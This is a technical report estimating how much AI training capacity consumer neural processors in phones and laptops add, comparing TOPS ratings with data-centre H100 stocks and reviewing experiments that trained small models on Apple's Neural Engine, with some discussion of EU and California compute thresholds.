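# How much AI training capacity the neural processors in phones, laptops and Macs add

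## What training requires and what neural processors were built to do

A neural processor, or NPU, is a block on a phone or laptop chip that multiplies matrices for neural networks at low power. Apple has built one, the Neural Engine, into its iPhone chips since 2017 and its Mac chips since 2020. In *Apple Neural Engine*, a guide based on reverse engineering, Bryngelson (2026) reports that more than 2.5 billion Apple devices are active and that nearly every iPhone and iPad among them has the engine. Microsoft uses the name Copilot+ PC for Windows laptops whose NPU can perform more than 40 trillion operations per second (TOPS). The combined ratings of all the NPUs in use rival those of the world's data-centre AI chips, at least on paper.

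Estimates like this matter to people who write rules for AI, because those rules rely on the fact that training a powerful model has so far required a large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes such sites as easy to detect and controlled by few organisations. It warns that newer training methods, which let distant machines cooperate over ordinary internet connections, could weaken this means of control, and it calls for a precise estimate of the computing power that people could pool from consumer graphics chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first pool to pass 10^18 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, but the paper cautions against applying that figure to AI, which is a very different workload.

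Billions of devices contain neural processors that rules aimed at data centres do not cover. Whether these processors amount to training capacity depends first on what training requires of a chip.

### A training step

A language model is mostly a stack of large matrices. Training changes the numbers in them, called weights, a little at a time. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual on training large models, divides each training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update.

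In the forward pass, a batch of text runs through the layers in order and the model predicts each next token. The machine keeps the intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass. It then measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse. At each layer, it computes how the error would change if each weight changed (the weight gradients) and how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which is used to compute the gradients for the layer before it. Finally, the optimizer (usually a method called Adam) adjusts every weight, using two running averages that it stores for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the gradient squared.

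Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, is the forward pass alone.

The arithmetic of all this is easy to count. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* does it for a single matrix of P by M weights with N tokens passing through:

- The forward pass uses each weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2NPM FLOP.
- The input gradients take another matrix product of the same size, so 2NPM more.
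- The weight gradients take a third, between the stored inputs and the error signal, for a further 2NPM.

The total is 6NPM, and PM is the number of weights, so training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token and inference about 2. EleutherAI writes the compute for a whole training run as C ≈ 6PD, where P is now the number of weights in the whole model and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

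The rule leaves out the arithmetic that transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, use to compare tokens with one another. How To Scale Your Model puts this at T/8D of the matrix work, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D here is the width of the model, or about 6% for 2,048 tokens and a width of 4,096. The rule also leaves out the optimizer update, which takes the same amount of arithmetic however little text the batch holds. Epoch AI finds that with small batches the work after the forward pass can rise from twice to three times the forward pass. In a language model, though, every token counts towards the batch, so even one passage of a few hundred tokens keeps the update's share of the arithmetic small. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, the 6 applies only to the weights in use, but the machine still has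 to store all of them.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data, takes less computation with a LoRA adapter. The adapter leaves each original matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and training changes only the thin ones. This reduces the arithmetic by only about a third, far less than it reduces the number of trained weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that the data still has to go forward through the frozen matrix (2 FLOP per weight) and the error signal still has to come back through it to reach the adapters in earlier layers (2 more). LoRA avoids only the computation of the frozen matrix's weight gradients. For a square matrix of width N and an adapter of rank R, which is the narrow dimension of the thin matrices, LoRA takes 2N² + 6NR multiply-adds per token, against 3N² for full fine-tuning. With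 N at 4,096 and R at 16, that is 4.05 FLOP per frozen weight, so 4 is a good rule of thumb.

In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. LoRA is therefore not a way to do pretraining, in which all of a model's weights are trained from scratch on a large body of data, with fewer resources.

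### Memory

Training needs much more than three times as much memory as inference. Too little memory can prevent a run altogether, while the extra arithmetic only slows it.

Number formats are part of the reason. INT8 stores one of 256 whole numbers in a byte. FP16 and BF16 are two-byte floating-point formats; BF16 covers a far wider range than FP16 but is less precise. FP32 takes four bytes and has both wide range and high precision. Inference works well with low-precision numbers, so the weights can be stored in fewer bits, which is called quantisation, with some loss of accuracy. Training needs more precision because each update is tiny compared with the weight it changes. Near 1, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.001 apart, so an update of 0.0001 is lost to rounding. The usual remedy is mixed-precision training, in which the chip does the large multiplications in 16 bits but applies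 the updates to an FP32 master copy of the weights.

For each weight, the machine holds 2 bytes for the working copy, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for Adam's two averages, or 16 in all. This count goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. *ZeRO* gives the example of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, which takes up only 3 GB but could not be trained on a 32 GB graphics chip with the standard software of the time. At 16 bytes per weight, training it requires 24 GB before any activations.

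Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and real training runs use more or less. Some software keeps the gradients in FP32 as well, which brings the total to 20 bytes by Hugging Face's count. The developers of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, kept Adam's averages in BF16. According to *Memory*, a case study of that model's training, this cut the master copy and averages from the usual 12 bytes to 8, though keeping gradients in FP32 added 2 bytes back.

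For models of a size that might plausibly go on a phone or laptop, the rules give these figures:

| | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for inference, 4-bit weights | 1.5 GB | 4 GB |
| Memory for inference, 16-bit weights | 6 GB | 16 GB |
| Memory for full training, before activations | 48 GB | 128 GB |
| FLOP per token, inference | 6 billion | 16 billion |
| FLOP per token, LoRA | 12 billion | 32 billion |
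| FLOP per token, full training | 18 billion | 48 billion |

Activations take additional memory, which grows with the amount of text in the batch. Hugging Face estimates it in bytes as L·s·b·h·(34 + 5·a·s/h), where L is the number of layers, s is the number of tokens per passage, b is the number of passages, h is the model's width and a is the number of attention heads (the units that compare tokens). By this formula, an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads needs about 31 GB for the activations from a single passage of 2,048 tokens. More than two-thirds of that holds the table of token comparisons. A common technique called FlashAttention recomputes the table instead of storing it, which reduces the total to about 9 GB.

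Software can save more memory by discarding most of the activations and repeating the forward pass when the backward pass needs them. Repeating all of it adds 2 FLOP per weight, so full training takes 8 FLOP per weight and LoRA takes 6. A device short of memory will often have to do this extra computation.

LoRA reduces memory use far more than it reduces arithmetic. The frozen weights need no gradients, master copy or averages, and they can stay quantised. Only the adapter needs the full 16 bytes per weight. Thinking Machines counts about 3 million weights in the smallest adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, which need under 50 MB of training state. An adapter of rank 256 on every matrix has 0.7 billion weights and would need about 11 GB. Training a small adapter on a 4-bit model of this size therefore takes little more than 4 GB, compared with 128 GB for full training, plus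 activations in both cases. This is why LoRA often comes up in discussions of training on phones.

### Inside a neural processor

An NPU is built around one operation, the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chips and Cheese's *Intel Meteor Lake’s NPU* examines a laptop chip that was current in 2024. Its NPU has two tiles that together perform 4,096 INT8 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. At 1.16 GHz, counting each as two operations, that gives 9.5 TOPS. FP16 runs at half the rate. Small programmable processors beside the multiply-accumulate arrays handle operations that do not fit the matrix pattern. They probably performed the only FP32 arithmetic that Chips and Cheese could get from the NPU, at a little over 50 billion operations per second, far slower than the arrays. Newer NPUs have much higher TOPS ratings.

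Each Intel tile has 2 MB of fast memory. Bryngelson finds a similar 2 MB limit on Apple's M1, beyond which the engine stalls while it fetches data from outside. A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in FP16 takes 34 MB, so a language model's weights have to stream in from main memory, which the NPU shares with everything else on the chip.

Number formats differ by maker. Microsoft tells developers that many NPUs support only low-bit integer arithmetic such as INT8, so an FP32 model has to be quantised before it will run on them. Apple's engine multiplies in FP16 and adds the products in a wider format. Its compiler accepts FP32 and BF16 as labels, but Bryngelson found no hardware support for either.

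Programs for these chips also have to be compiled in advance. The compiler fixes the order and shape of every operation and plans each movement of data, and on Apple's engine the finished program cannot branch on a value it computes while running. This suits inference well, because an app runs the same frozen model thousands of times. But a model can fail to compile if it uses something the software doesn't support. When Chips and Cheese tried to run the image generator Stable Diffusion on Intel's NPU, one part failed because it needed 64-bit numbers and another because it used an unsupported operation. The site ended up using a version that Intel had apparently prepared itself. Training fits this design less well, because the weights change at every step and computing gradients requires its own operations. Apple's engine has no backward operations, although Bryngelson built training steps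 out of forward ones.

A phone or laptop chip with a neural processor (NPU) nearly always has a graphics processor (GPU) too, and the two are easy to confuse when adding up a device's "AI power". Both use the same main memory, but the GPU is programmable and routinely handles FP32. On Stable Diffusion, Chips and Cheese measured Meteor Lake's GPU at 62% faster than the NPU, even though the GPU was running the full FP32 model and the NPU a quantised one. The NPU used less power. The part of the chip that contains it rarely drew more than 7 watts, while the GPU could reach 20. Apple's engine compares better with the GPU on the same chip. Bryngelson found it 3.8 times faster on a typical image-processing operation, with nine times the energy efficiency, but 2.7 times slower when generating text in batches of 16. Neither processor is faster at everything, and a figure for one is a poor guide to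 the other's performance.

A discrete graphics card, the kind in a gaming PC, is a separate chip with its own fast memory and a far larger power supply. Chips and Cheese put its performance an order of magnitude above the NPU's. These cards are the obvious consumer hardware for pooled training. Counting them would be reasonable, but the total would not measure the capacity of neural processors.

### The H100 and the legal thresholds

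Analysts often express large amounts of computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing the total rate by that of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The unit has no official definition, and the result depends on which rate is used for the H100. Nvidia's headline figure for 16-bit arithmetic is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, but that assumes matrices with half their entries set to zero in a fixed pattern. The peak for ordinary training is half that, about 990 trillion, and *Resource Accounting for Transformer Models*, a set of worked exercises, also uses the halved figure. Below, an H100-equivalent means 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second at peak. No chip reaches its peak on real work, and the share it reaches is called its utilisation. Assuming 40% utilisation, the 70-billion-weight run above would take 1,024 H100s about 180 days.

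That run would still fall below the thresholds in current law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which is relevant to INT8 chips, and it also counts later fine-tuning. Reaching the EU threshold would take about 800 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation, and reaching California's would take about 8,000.

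Both laws are in force. The EU amended its Act in 2026, but the changes described in the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), mostly concern high-risk systems. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In the United States, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats California's law as a first step whose implementation is still taking shape. More legislation may follow. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised federal bill and new Californian proposals that include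 emergency shutdowns.

Both thresholds count the operations used to train a model, wherever they took place, so a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP on a hundred million phones would exceed California's threshold just as one trained in a data centre would. Such a run could escape the rules only if nobody noticed it or no single company was in charge of it. Kryś and colleagues raise both concerns about decentralised training in general. Whether these concerns extend to neural processors depends on how much of the training arithmetic the chips can do.

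## Converting advertised TOPS into comparable computing power

Nobody has to run a program on a chip to give it a TOPS rating. The number follows from the chip's design, by a formula that Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* sets out:

TOPS = 2 × number of multiply-accumulate units × clock frequency ÷ 1 trillion

The formula multiplies by 2 because each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. It reproduces the 9.5 TOPS figure for Intel's Meteor Lake NPU. Chips and Cheese describes 1,024 small engines that each do four INT8 multiply-accumulates per cycle, or 4,096 in all. Doubling that and multiplying by 1.16 billion cycles per second gives 9.5 trillion operations per second.

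The formula assumes that every unit has something to multiply on every cycle and that the chip runs at its highest clock speed, since makers generally quote TOPS at peak frequency. Qualcomm warns that higher frequencies use more power and produce more heat. Real programs run slower than the formula predicts, sometimes by a lot. Chips and Cheese ran plain FP16 matrix multiplications, about the easiest task for an NPU, on the Meteor Lake NPU and got at most 1.35 trillion FLOP per second out of a theoretical 4.7 trillion. Startup time slowed the small matrices. At 7,168 by 7,168, speed fell sharply, perhaps because the data no longer fitted in the NPU's fast memory.

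### What makes a rating larger

The number format matters most for training. Qualcomm calls INT8 the industry standard for quoting TOPS, but training mostly needs 16-bit floating-point numbers. Meteor Lake's FP16 speed is half its advertised rating. Halving the rating is a reasonable first guess for other chips, though an NPU that handles only low-bit integers has no 16-bit rate.

Advertised figures may also be doubled because they assume sparsity, meaning that half the entries in a matrix are zero. The rate without this assumption is called the dense rate. The H100's figures are easy to confuse because 1,979 trillion operations per second is both its FP16 rate with sparsity and its dense INT8 rate. Its dense FP16 rate is 990 trillion and its INT8 rate with sparsity is nearly 4,000 trillion, so using the wrong figure gives an error of a factor of two or four. In comparisons with phones, this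 mistake usually overstates the data centre's relative computing power.

Advertised TOPS figures also differ in which parts of the chip they count. Intel gives the NPU in its top Core Ultra Series 3 laptop chips, also known as Panther Lake, 50 TOPS. AwesomeITV's *Intel Panther Lake CES 2026* lists the same family at up to 180 TOPS. The other 130 must come from the graphics processor and the CPU. Adding them is reasonable for estimating what the whole laptop can do, but it makes the neural processor look more than three times as powerful as it is. The total is also probably too high for the laptop, since the parts share memory and cooling and are unlikely to reach their peaks together.

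### Ratings in late 2026

When Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro in September, it promised "double the AI processing power" of the previous chip but gave no TOPS figure. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) puts the iPhone's Neural Engine at about 35 TOPS for three generations, from the A17 Pro to the A19 Pro, so the new A20 Pro should reach about 70. The engine's core count also doubled, from 16 to 32. This suggests that Apple doubled the hardware and did not change how it counts TOPS, although TechSpot's *Apple says new A20 Pro chip can sustain twice the performance* notes that the new engine can also use 8-bit floating-point numbers.

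Qualcomm, which makes the chips in many Android phones, has also moved away from advertising TOPS for them. It advertised the NPU in 2025's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 as 37% faster than the previous one. The figure of 100 TOPS for that chip is an expectation from an outside firm, Jon Peddie Research. Before launching the Gen 6 in September 2026, Qualcomm promoted the new NPU by the size of model it can run, up to 30 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, according to Android Authority's *Qualcomm's next Snapdragon flagship chip wants your AI agents to stay on-device* (2026). The size of model a chip can run depends at least as much on memory as on arithmetic speed.

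Laptop makers still publish TOPS, perhaps because Microsoft defines a Copilot+ PC by them. The last column of this table shows how many of each device would match one H100 on paper, calculated by dividing the H100's dense INT8 rate by the device's rating.

| Chip | Device | NPU rating in TOPS | Number format | Devices per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro to A19 Pro | iPhones, 2023–25 | about 35 | Probably INT8 | 57 |
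| Apple A20 Pro | iPhone 18 Pro, 2026 | about 70, implied | 8-bit, format not stated | 28 |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Android phones, 2025 | 100, outside estimate | Not stated | 20 |
| Apple M4 | Macs and iPads, 2024 | 38 | INT8 | 52 |
| Apple M6 | Mac mini, 2026 | about 76, implied | 8-bit, format not stated | 26 |
| Snapdragon X2 Elite | Windows laptops | 80 | INT8 by convention | 25 |
| Intel Core Ultra Series 3 | Windows laptops, 2026 | 50 | INT8 by convention | 40 |
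| AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | Windows laptops, 2024 | 50 | INT8 by convention | 40 |

The M6 figure takes the M4's 38 TOPS and applies Apple's claim of up to twice the peak compute of previous generations.

TOPS ratings are an unreliable guide even to which laptop is faster, and by how much. Notebookcheck's *Hexagon NPU 6 in the Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme* reports that Qualcomm's 80-TOPS NPU is up to 95% faster than the M4's and 122% faster than the one in Intel's Lunar Lake, which Intel rates at 48 TOPS. If speed were proportional to the ratings, Qualcomm's lead would be 111% over the M4 and 67% over Lunar Lake. Intel's chip therefore trails by more than its rating implies, and Apple's by slightly less.

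### Apple's M4 put to the test

The M4 is the best case for checking a rating because independent programmers have gained direct access to its Neural Engine. *ANE Training*, a research project that uses Apple's undocumented interfaces, timed the engine on a chain of 128 convolutions. A convolution is an image-processing operation, and the simple form used here amounts to a matrix multiplication, which makes the arithmetic operations easy to count. The chain takes about 275 billion of them. The engine finished in 14.8 milliseconds in FP16, or 18.6 trillion operations per second, and in 7.8 milliseconds with INT8 weights and activations, or 35.1 trillion per second.

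The measurements therefore support Apple's 38 TOPS as an 8-bit peak. The INT8 run reached 92% of it, and the FP16 run reached 98% of half of it. Apple's engine came much closer to its advertised figure than Meteor Lake did in Chips and Cheese's tests, but the runs used a chain of identical, well-shaped multiplications, which is about the easiest kind of work. Real training steps on the same engine use only a small fraction of the peak.

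It is less clear how the engine handles INT8. Early work on the M4 concluded that INT8 saves only memory bandwidth and that the multiplications still run in FP16, which fits Bryngelson's finding about the hardware. The 38 TOPS would then be the 16-bit rate doubled to follow convention. But the later benchmark ran 1.88 times as fast in INT8, which is hard to reconcile with this view. *ANE Training* links the gain to memory traffic, because 8-bit activations need half as much bandwidth between stages of the work. Less traffic can help only if the FP16 run was waiting for data, which would mean the multipliers can do more than 19 trillion operations per second. The engine may instead have a faster INT8 mode, and the timings are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

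The dispute makes little difference to the comparison for training. The fastest 16-bit rate in these tests is just under 19 trillion FLOP per second, so about 53 M4 engines match one H100 at its dense 16-bit rate of 990 trillion. The INT8 ratings give 52. If a chip runs FP16 at half its INT8 rate, as the H100 does, either format gives the same ratio as long as it is used for both chips. Dividing a phone's INT8 rating by the H100's FP16 rate would double the phone's computing power relative to the H100.

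### How many AI chips the world has

This report compares neural processors with the stock of data-centre chips, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei by their peak 8-bit rates. By May, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had raised the estimate to roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

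Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at that point if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if it takes six. Phone counts used in the comparison also include many devices that are not in use.

The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Spending plans suggest two- to threefold growth, which would bring cumulative sales to between 40 and 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the group's newest release, does not update the world total, but it puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and the combined use of the five largest developers at about 6.1 million. This report compares the totals below with the 20 million figure because most of them describe devices sold by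 about the same date.

### Intel's four "ZOPS"

PC Gamer's *Intel says it has shipped nearly 100 million AI PC processors* reports that Intel fellow Tom Petersen said at a January 2026 briefing that the company's installed base of AI PCs had reached four "ZOPS". He defined a ZOP as both a trillion million operations and a billion TOPS, but the second is a thousand times larger. Only the second makes sense, because four billion TOPS across 100 million processors is 40 TOPS each.

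An average of 40 TOPS is too high for the NPUs alone. Petersen said the AI PCs started with Meteor Lake, whose NPU has 9.5 TOPS by the calculation above, and continued with Lunar Lake, whose NPU has 48. To average 40, nearly four in five of the processors would have to be Lunar Lake, which is newer and went mainly into thin premium laptops.

Whole-chip ratings explain the number much better. Panther Lake's whole-chip figure is 3.6 times its NPU rating. The same ratio would put Meteor Lake at 34 TOPS, so only a modest share of faster chips would be needed to bring the average to 40. Petersen also described future uses running on "the NPU and the GPU" together. Intel gave no breakdown at the briefing, but it very probably counted graphics processors, and perhaps CPUs as well.

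If the four ZOPS figure is taken at face value, dividing it by the H100's dense INT8 rate gives 2.0 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world stock and slightly more than OpenAI was using. Counting only the NPUs, and assuming every processor was a Meteor Lake, reduces the total to under half a million. The actual figure for the NPUs is between the two, probably closer to the lower one. Petersen said that Intel does not collect data on how people use the chips, so it could not tell PC Gamer how many of these operations do any AI work.

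### 9,278 exaFLOPS of smartphones

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a much larger number in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, a position paper which argues that people's own devices could break the large companies' hold on training. They estimate that the smartphones sold from 2020 to 2024 have a combined speed of 9,278 exaFLOPS, or 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP per second. For each year, they multiply the number of phones each brand shipped by an average speed for that brand's chips, then add up the results. The shipments total 6.17 billion phones, so the average phone contributes 1.5 trillion FLOP per second.

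The paper's figures evidently describe the phones' graphics processors working in FP32, not their NPUs. It lists the iPhone 16 at about 2 trillion FLOP per second, although the phone's Neural Engine is rated at 35 TOPS, and it compares phones with the H100's FP32 rate. The total is often useful in arguments about "edge AI", but it doesn't measure the capacity of neural processors.

The estimate's largest error is in its comparison with the H100. Shen and colleagues use an FP32 rate of 59.3 trillion FLOP per second, which excludes the H100's matrix units, although these do nearly all the computation in training. On that basis, 30 iPhones equal one H100, and the whole fleet equals 156 million H100s, almost eight times the world's stock. Both the phone and H100 rates are FP32, but no one trains a large language model on an H100 without the matrix units. At the H100's dense 16-bit rate, 495 iPhones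 equal one H100, and the fleet equals 9.4 million. If the phones' graphics processors run FP16 at twice their FP32 speed, as many do, the fleet equals 19 million H100s, roughly the world's stock.

The same correction applies to the paper's claim that about 60,000 phones working in perfect parallel could match the 2,048 data-centre chips used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the 16-bit rate, it would take about a million phones, still assuming perfect parallelism.

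Two inputs push up the total that Shen and colleagues call a reliable lower bound. First, for 2024 they give all 223 million Samsung phones a flagship's speed of about 3.4 trillion FLOP per second, well above the iPhone's, although Samsung sells many cheap phones. They treat Xiaomi and OPPO similarly, and the three brands supply more than two-thirds of that year's total. Second, they count phones that are no longer in use. Only about 4.5 billion smartphones are in use, so at least 1.7 billion of the 6.17 billion phones in the sum have gone out of service, and more if some people still use phones from before 2020. Scaling the 9.4 million H100-equivalents down to 4.5 billion phones gives 6.8 million, before any correction for the cheap phones.

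### Ten times the data centres

In *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?*, Peter Jarich compares phones' neural processors with data-centre GPUs as a thought experiment. Jarich heads GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body. He assumes 5 billion phones, rounded up from 4.5 billion to keep the arithmetic easy, each with the 40 TOPS of a top-end chip. That makes 200 billion TOPS, ten times the 20 billion he gets from 5 million data-centre GPUs at 4,000 TOPS each.

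Nvidia's 4,000 TOPS rating assumes sparsity. The dense rate is half that, which raises the phones' lead over 5 million GPUs to twenty to one. But the 5 million was a guess at a future total, and by the end of 2025 the world had already bought four times that much computing power, which Epoch AI estimates at 20 million H100-equivalents. The phones come to 101 million H100-equivalents, five times as much.

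So the idea still holds up when its data-centre side is updated, but the phone side is much weaker. Jarich admits that very few of today's smartphones have such high-end chips, yet the whole result assumes that they all do. It takes about a billion phones at 40 TOPS to equal the 20 million H100-equivalents. Apple, the easiest maker to check, ships about 230 million iPhones a year, according to Shen and colleagues' paper. Even if every iPhone sold over two years had a 35-TOPS engine, they would add up to 8 million H100-equivalents, which is a lot for one company's phones but far below 101 million.

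| What is counted | Devices | Rate per device | Nominal H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel AI PCs, as announced | 100 million | 40 TOPS | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Intel AI PCs, NPU only, if all were Meteor Lake | 100 million | 9.5 TOPS | 0.5 million | 2% |
| Phones sold 2020–24, against the H100's FP32 rate | 6.17 billion | 1.5 TFLOP/s | 156 million | 780% |
| Phones sold 2020–24, against the H100's 16-bit rate | 6.17 billion | 1.5 TFLOP/s | 9.4 million | 47% |
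| All phones in use, if all had top-end NPUs | 5 billion | 40 TOPS | 101 million | 505% |

Every figure in this table is nominal, meaning it assumes that each device runs at its peak rate all day and that its owner has agreed to this.

### Which side is growing faster

Better chips spread only as fast as people replace their phones, and the 2026 memory chip shortage is likely to slow replacement by making phones more expensive. Makers shipped 1.22 billion phones in 2024. If every phone in a year's shipments had 40 TOPS, the year would add 25 million nominal H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's growth rates, data centres are on course to add between 20 and 40 million in 2026, and their operators buy those chips in order to run them. With a realistic mix of cheap and expensive phones, data centres are adding more capacity than phones even in nominal terms.

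## Running a training step on a chip built for inference

The totals above use every neural processor's full rated speed, but the makers designed these chips and their software to run finished models. Programmers and researchers have still trained models on NPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and their measurements are a better guide to usable training speed than TOPS ratings.

### Four obstacles

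Vendor software generally offers only the forward pass on the neural processor. Apps reach Apple's Neural Engine through Core ML, a framework that takes a finished model and divides it among the CPU, the GPU and the engine. Core ML can also fine-tune a model on the device, but Bryngelson found that the backward pass then runs on the GPU or the CPU, even if the forward pass runs on the engine. Qualcomm's inference interface doesn't offer a backward pass on the neural processor either.

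A second difficulty is that Apple's compiler normally writes a model's weights into the program it produces. Training changes the weights at every step, but recompiling each time is slow, and the compiler stops working after about 119 compilations in one process.

The backward pass also reads the weights in the other direction. In a layer whose weight matrix W has one row for each output and one column for each input, the forward pass computes Y = XWᵀ, so each output combines the inputs with one row of W. The backward pass starts from dY, the error signal at the outputs, and computes the input gradients as dX = dY·W, so each input gradient combines that signal with one column of W. Full training also needs the weight gradients, dW = dYᵀX. An inference chip holds W in tiles laid out for the forward product, and its software has fast routines only for that product. Storing a second, transposed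 copy of W would double the memory for weights. Where a backward routine does exist, it may never have been run. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* reports one in MLX, Apple's open-source machine-learning framework, that no program had ever used and that gave wrong results.

Number formats cause the fourth problem. FP16 has a maximum of 65,504, and its smallest value above zero is about 0.00000006. Gradients are often tiny, so some round to zero and their weights stop updating. A sum that passes 65,504 becomes infinity, which soon turns other values into NaN ("not a number") and ruins the run. Apple's and Qualcomm's chips add up products in a wider format but round the total to FP16 when they write it out, so storing it in FP32 afterwards cannot recover what the rounding lost.

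Programmers usually deal with vanishing gradients by loss scaling. They multiply the error by a large constant before the backward pass, which scales every gradient equally, then divide the gradients by that constant before updating the weights. If the constant is too large, the biggest gradients exceed the largest value the number format can hold.

### Apple's engine, training every weight

A developer who goes by maderix bypassed Core ML by reverse-engineering the private interfaces beneath it. The resulting project, *ANE Training*, trains language models with 109 million and 596 million weights on an M4. The engine runs most of the forward pass and computes the input gradients. The CPU computes the weight gradients, runs the Adam optimizer and handles smaller jobs such as the loss. By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, the engine does about two-thirds of the matrix arithmetic and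 the CPU does one-third. The two work in parallel, and the CPU can still be computing weight gradients when the next forward pass begins.

Some of the engine's operations do not work as described. A language model needs a mask to stop each token from drawing on later ones. The engine's built-in attention operation accepts a mask, but the mask has no effect on the result. The project therefore splits attention into two matrix multiplications on the engine and does the masking on the CPU between them.

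The first version recompiled its programs as the weights changed, and restarted itself to get past the compilation limit. The current version packs the weights into the same input array as the activations, and the compiled program slices the array apart. The engine therefore handles the weights as ordinary data, and they can change without recompiling. A step takes 91 milliseconds for the smaller model and 412 for the larger. To keep gradients from vanishing, the project multiplies the loss by 256 times the number of layers, which is 3,072 for the smaller model's 12 layers.

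The project estimates that training uses 5–9% of the engine's peak. It gives that peak as 15.8 trillion FLOP per second but elsewhere measures 18.6 trillion, so the training rate is between about 0.8 and 1.7 trillion FLOP per second.

*Orion* (Kumaresan, March 2026) describes a second system that divides the work between engine and CPU in much the same way. It runs on an M4 Max and trains a model with 110 million weights on short children's stories. Orion keeps the weights inside the compiled programs and changes them there. It compiles 72 programs at the start, 60 of which contain weights. Recompiling took about 4,200 milliseconds per step, compared with 908 for the training computation. But the system can also unload a program, overwrite its weight files on disk and reload it with the new weights. Reloading all 60 takes 494 milliseconds.

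The full step fell from 5,108 to 1,345 milliseconds, and a run of 1,000 steps from about 85 minutes to 22. Counting only the 849 milliseconds of computation in each step, Kumaresan reports a speed of 0.656 trillion FLOP per second, which is 3.5% of the roughly 19 trillion that the engine reaches in benchmarks. Over the whole step, including the reload, the speed is 0.41 trillion, or 2.2% of the peak. Both percentages are below maderix's 5–9%, and the reload explains only part of the difference.

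The engine can multiply quickly despite these low shares. Kumaresan reports that maderix measured it at 94% of its peak on a program that chains 16 to 64 operations together, but at only about 30% on a single operation. Splitting a training step between the engine and the CPU breaks up these long chains. Each handover also takes time, and the engine may sit idle while the CPU finishes its part.

Orion is better evidence about speed than about learning. Over the 1,000 steps with reloading, the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) fell from 12.3 to either 8.9 or 9.6; the paper gives both figures. Guessing evenly among the model's 32,000 possible tokens would give a loss of about 10.4, so the model had learned very little. The earlier version, which recompiled at every step, reached 6.2 in the same number of steps at the same learning rate. Kumaresan attributes the difference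 to the order of the training samples in the two runs. This is a big gap for sample order alone to cause, and a fault in the reloading could also explain it.

ANEgpt, an earlier project that Orion builds on, produced NaN after one step whenever it resumed from saved weights. Kumaresan traced this to three bugs. The software compiled its programs before it loaded the saved weights, it wrote corrupted weight files, and large activations overflowed FP16. Only the overflow had to do with the hardware, and limiting activations to the FP16 range fixed it.

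### A whole step on the engine

Bryngelson ran the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update on Apple's Neural Engine, using only operations that its compiler already accepts for inference. The CPU therefore doesn't have to do a third of the matrix work.

This is possible because the gradient of an ordinary operation is made of ordinary operations. Matrix multiplications are easy to handle this way, but convolutions are harder. The engine can compute a convolution's input gradient directly, because its forward convolution has a transposed mode, but it has no operation for the weight gradient. Bryngelson's software computes the weight gradient by cutting the input into patches and using a matrix multiplication. It builds the backward pass as a second forward program and the optimizer update as a third, and it can fuse all three into one.

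The weights are inputs to the program, as in maderix's current version. The software also uses the same memory for the input buffer that holds the old weights and the output buffer that receives the updated ones, so each step writes the new weights where the next step will read them. Adam's averages stay in place in the same way. The CPU supplies only a batch of data and the learning rate.

Bryngelson compared the gradients with exact formulas or numerical estimates and found that their directions matched to four decimal places. A small network that recognises handwritten digits reached 90.8% accuracy on an M1 after 300 steps and 90.7% on an M5.

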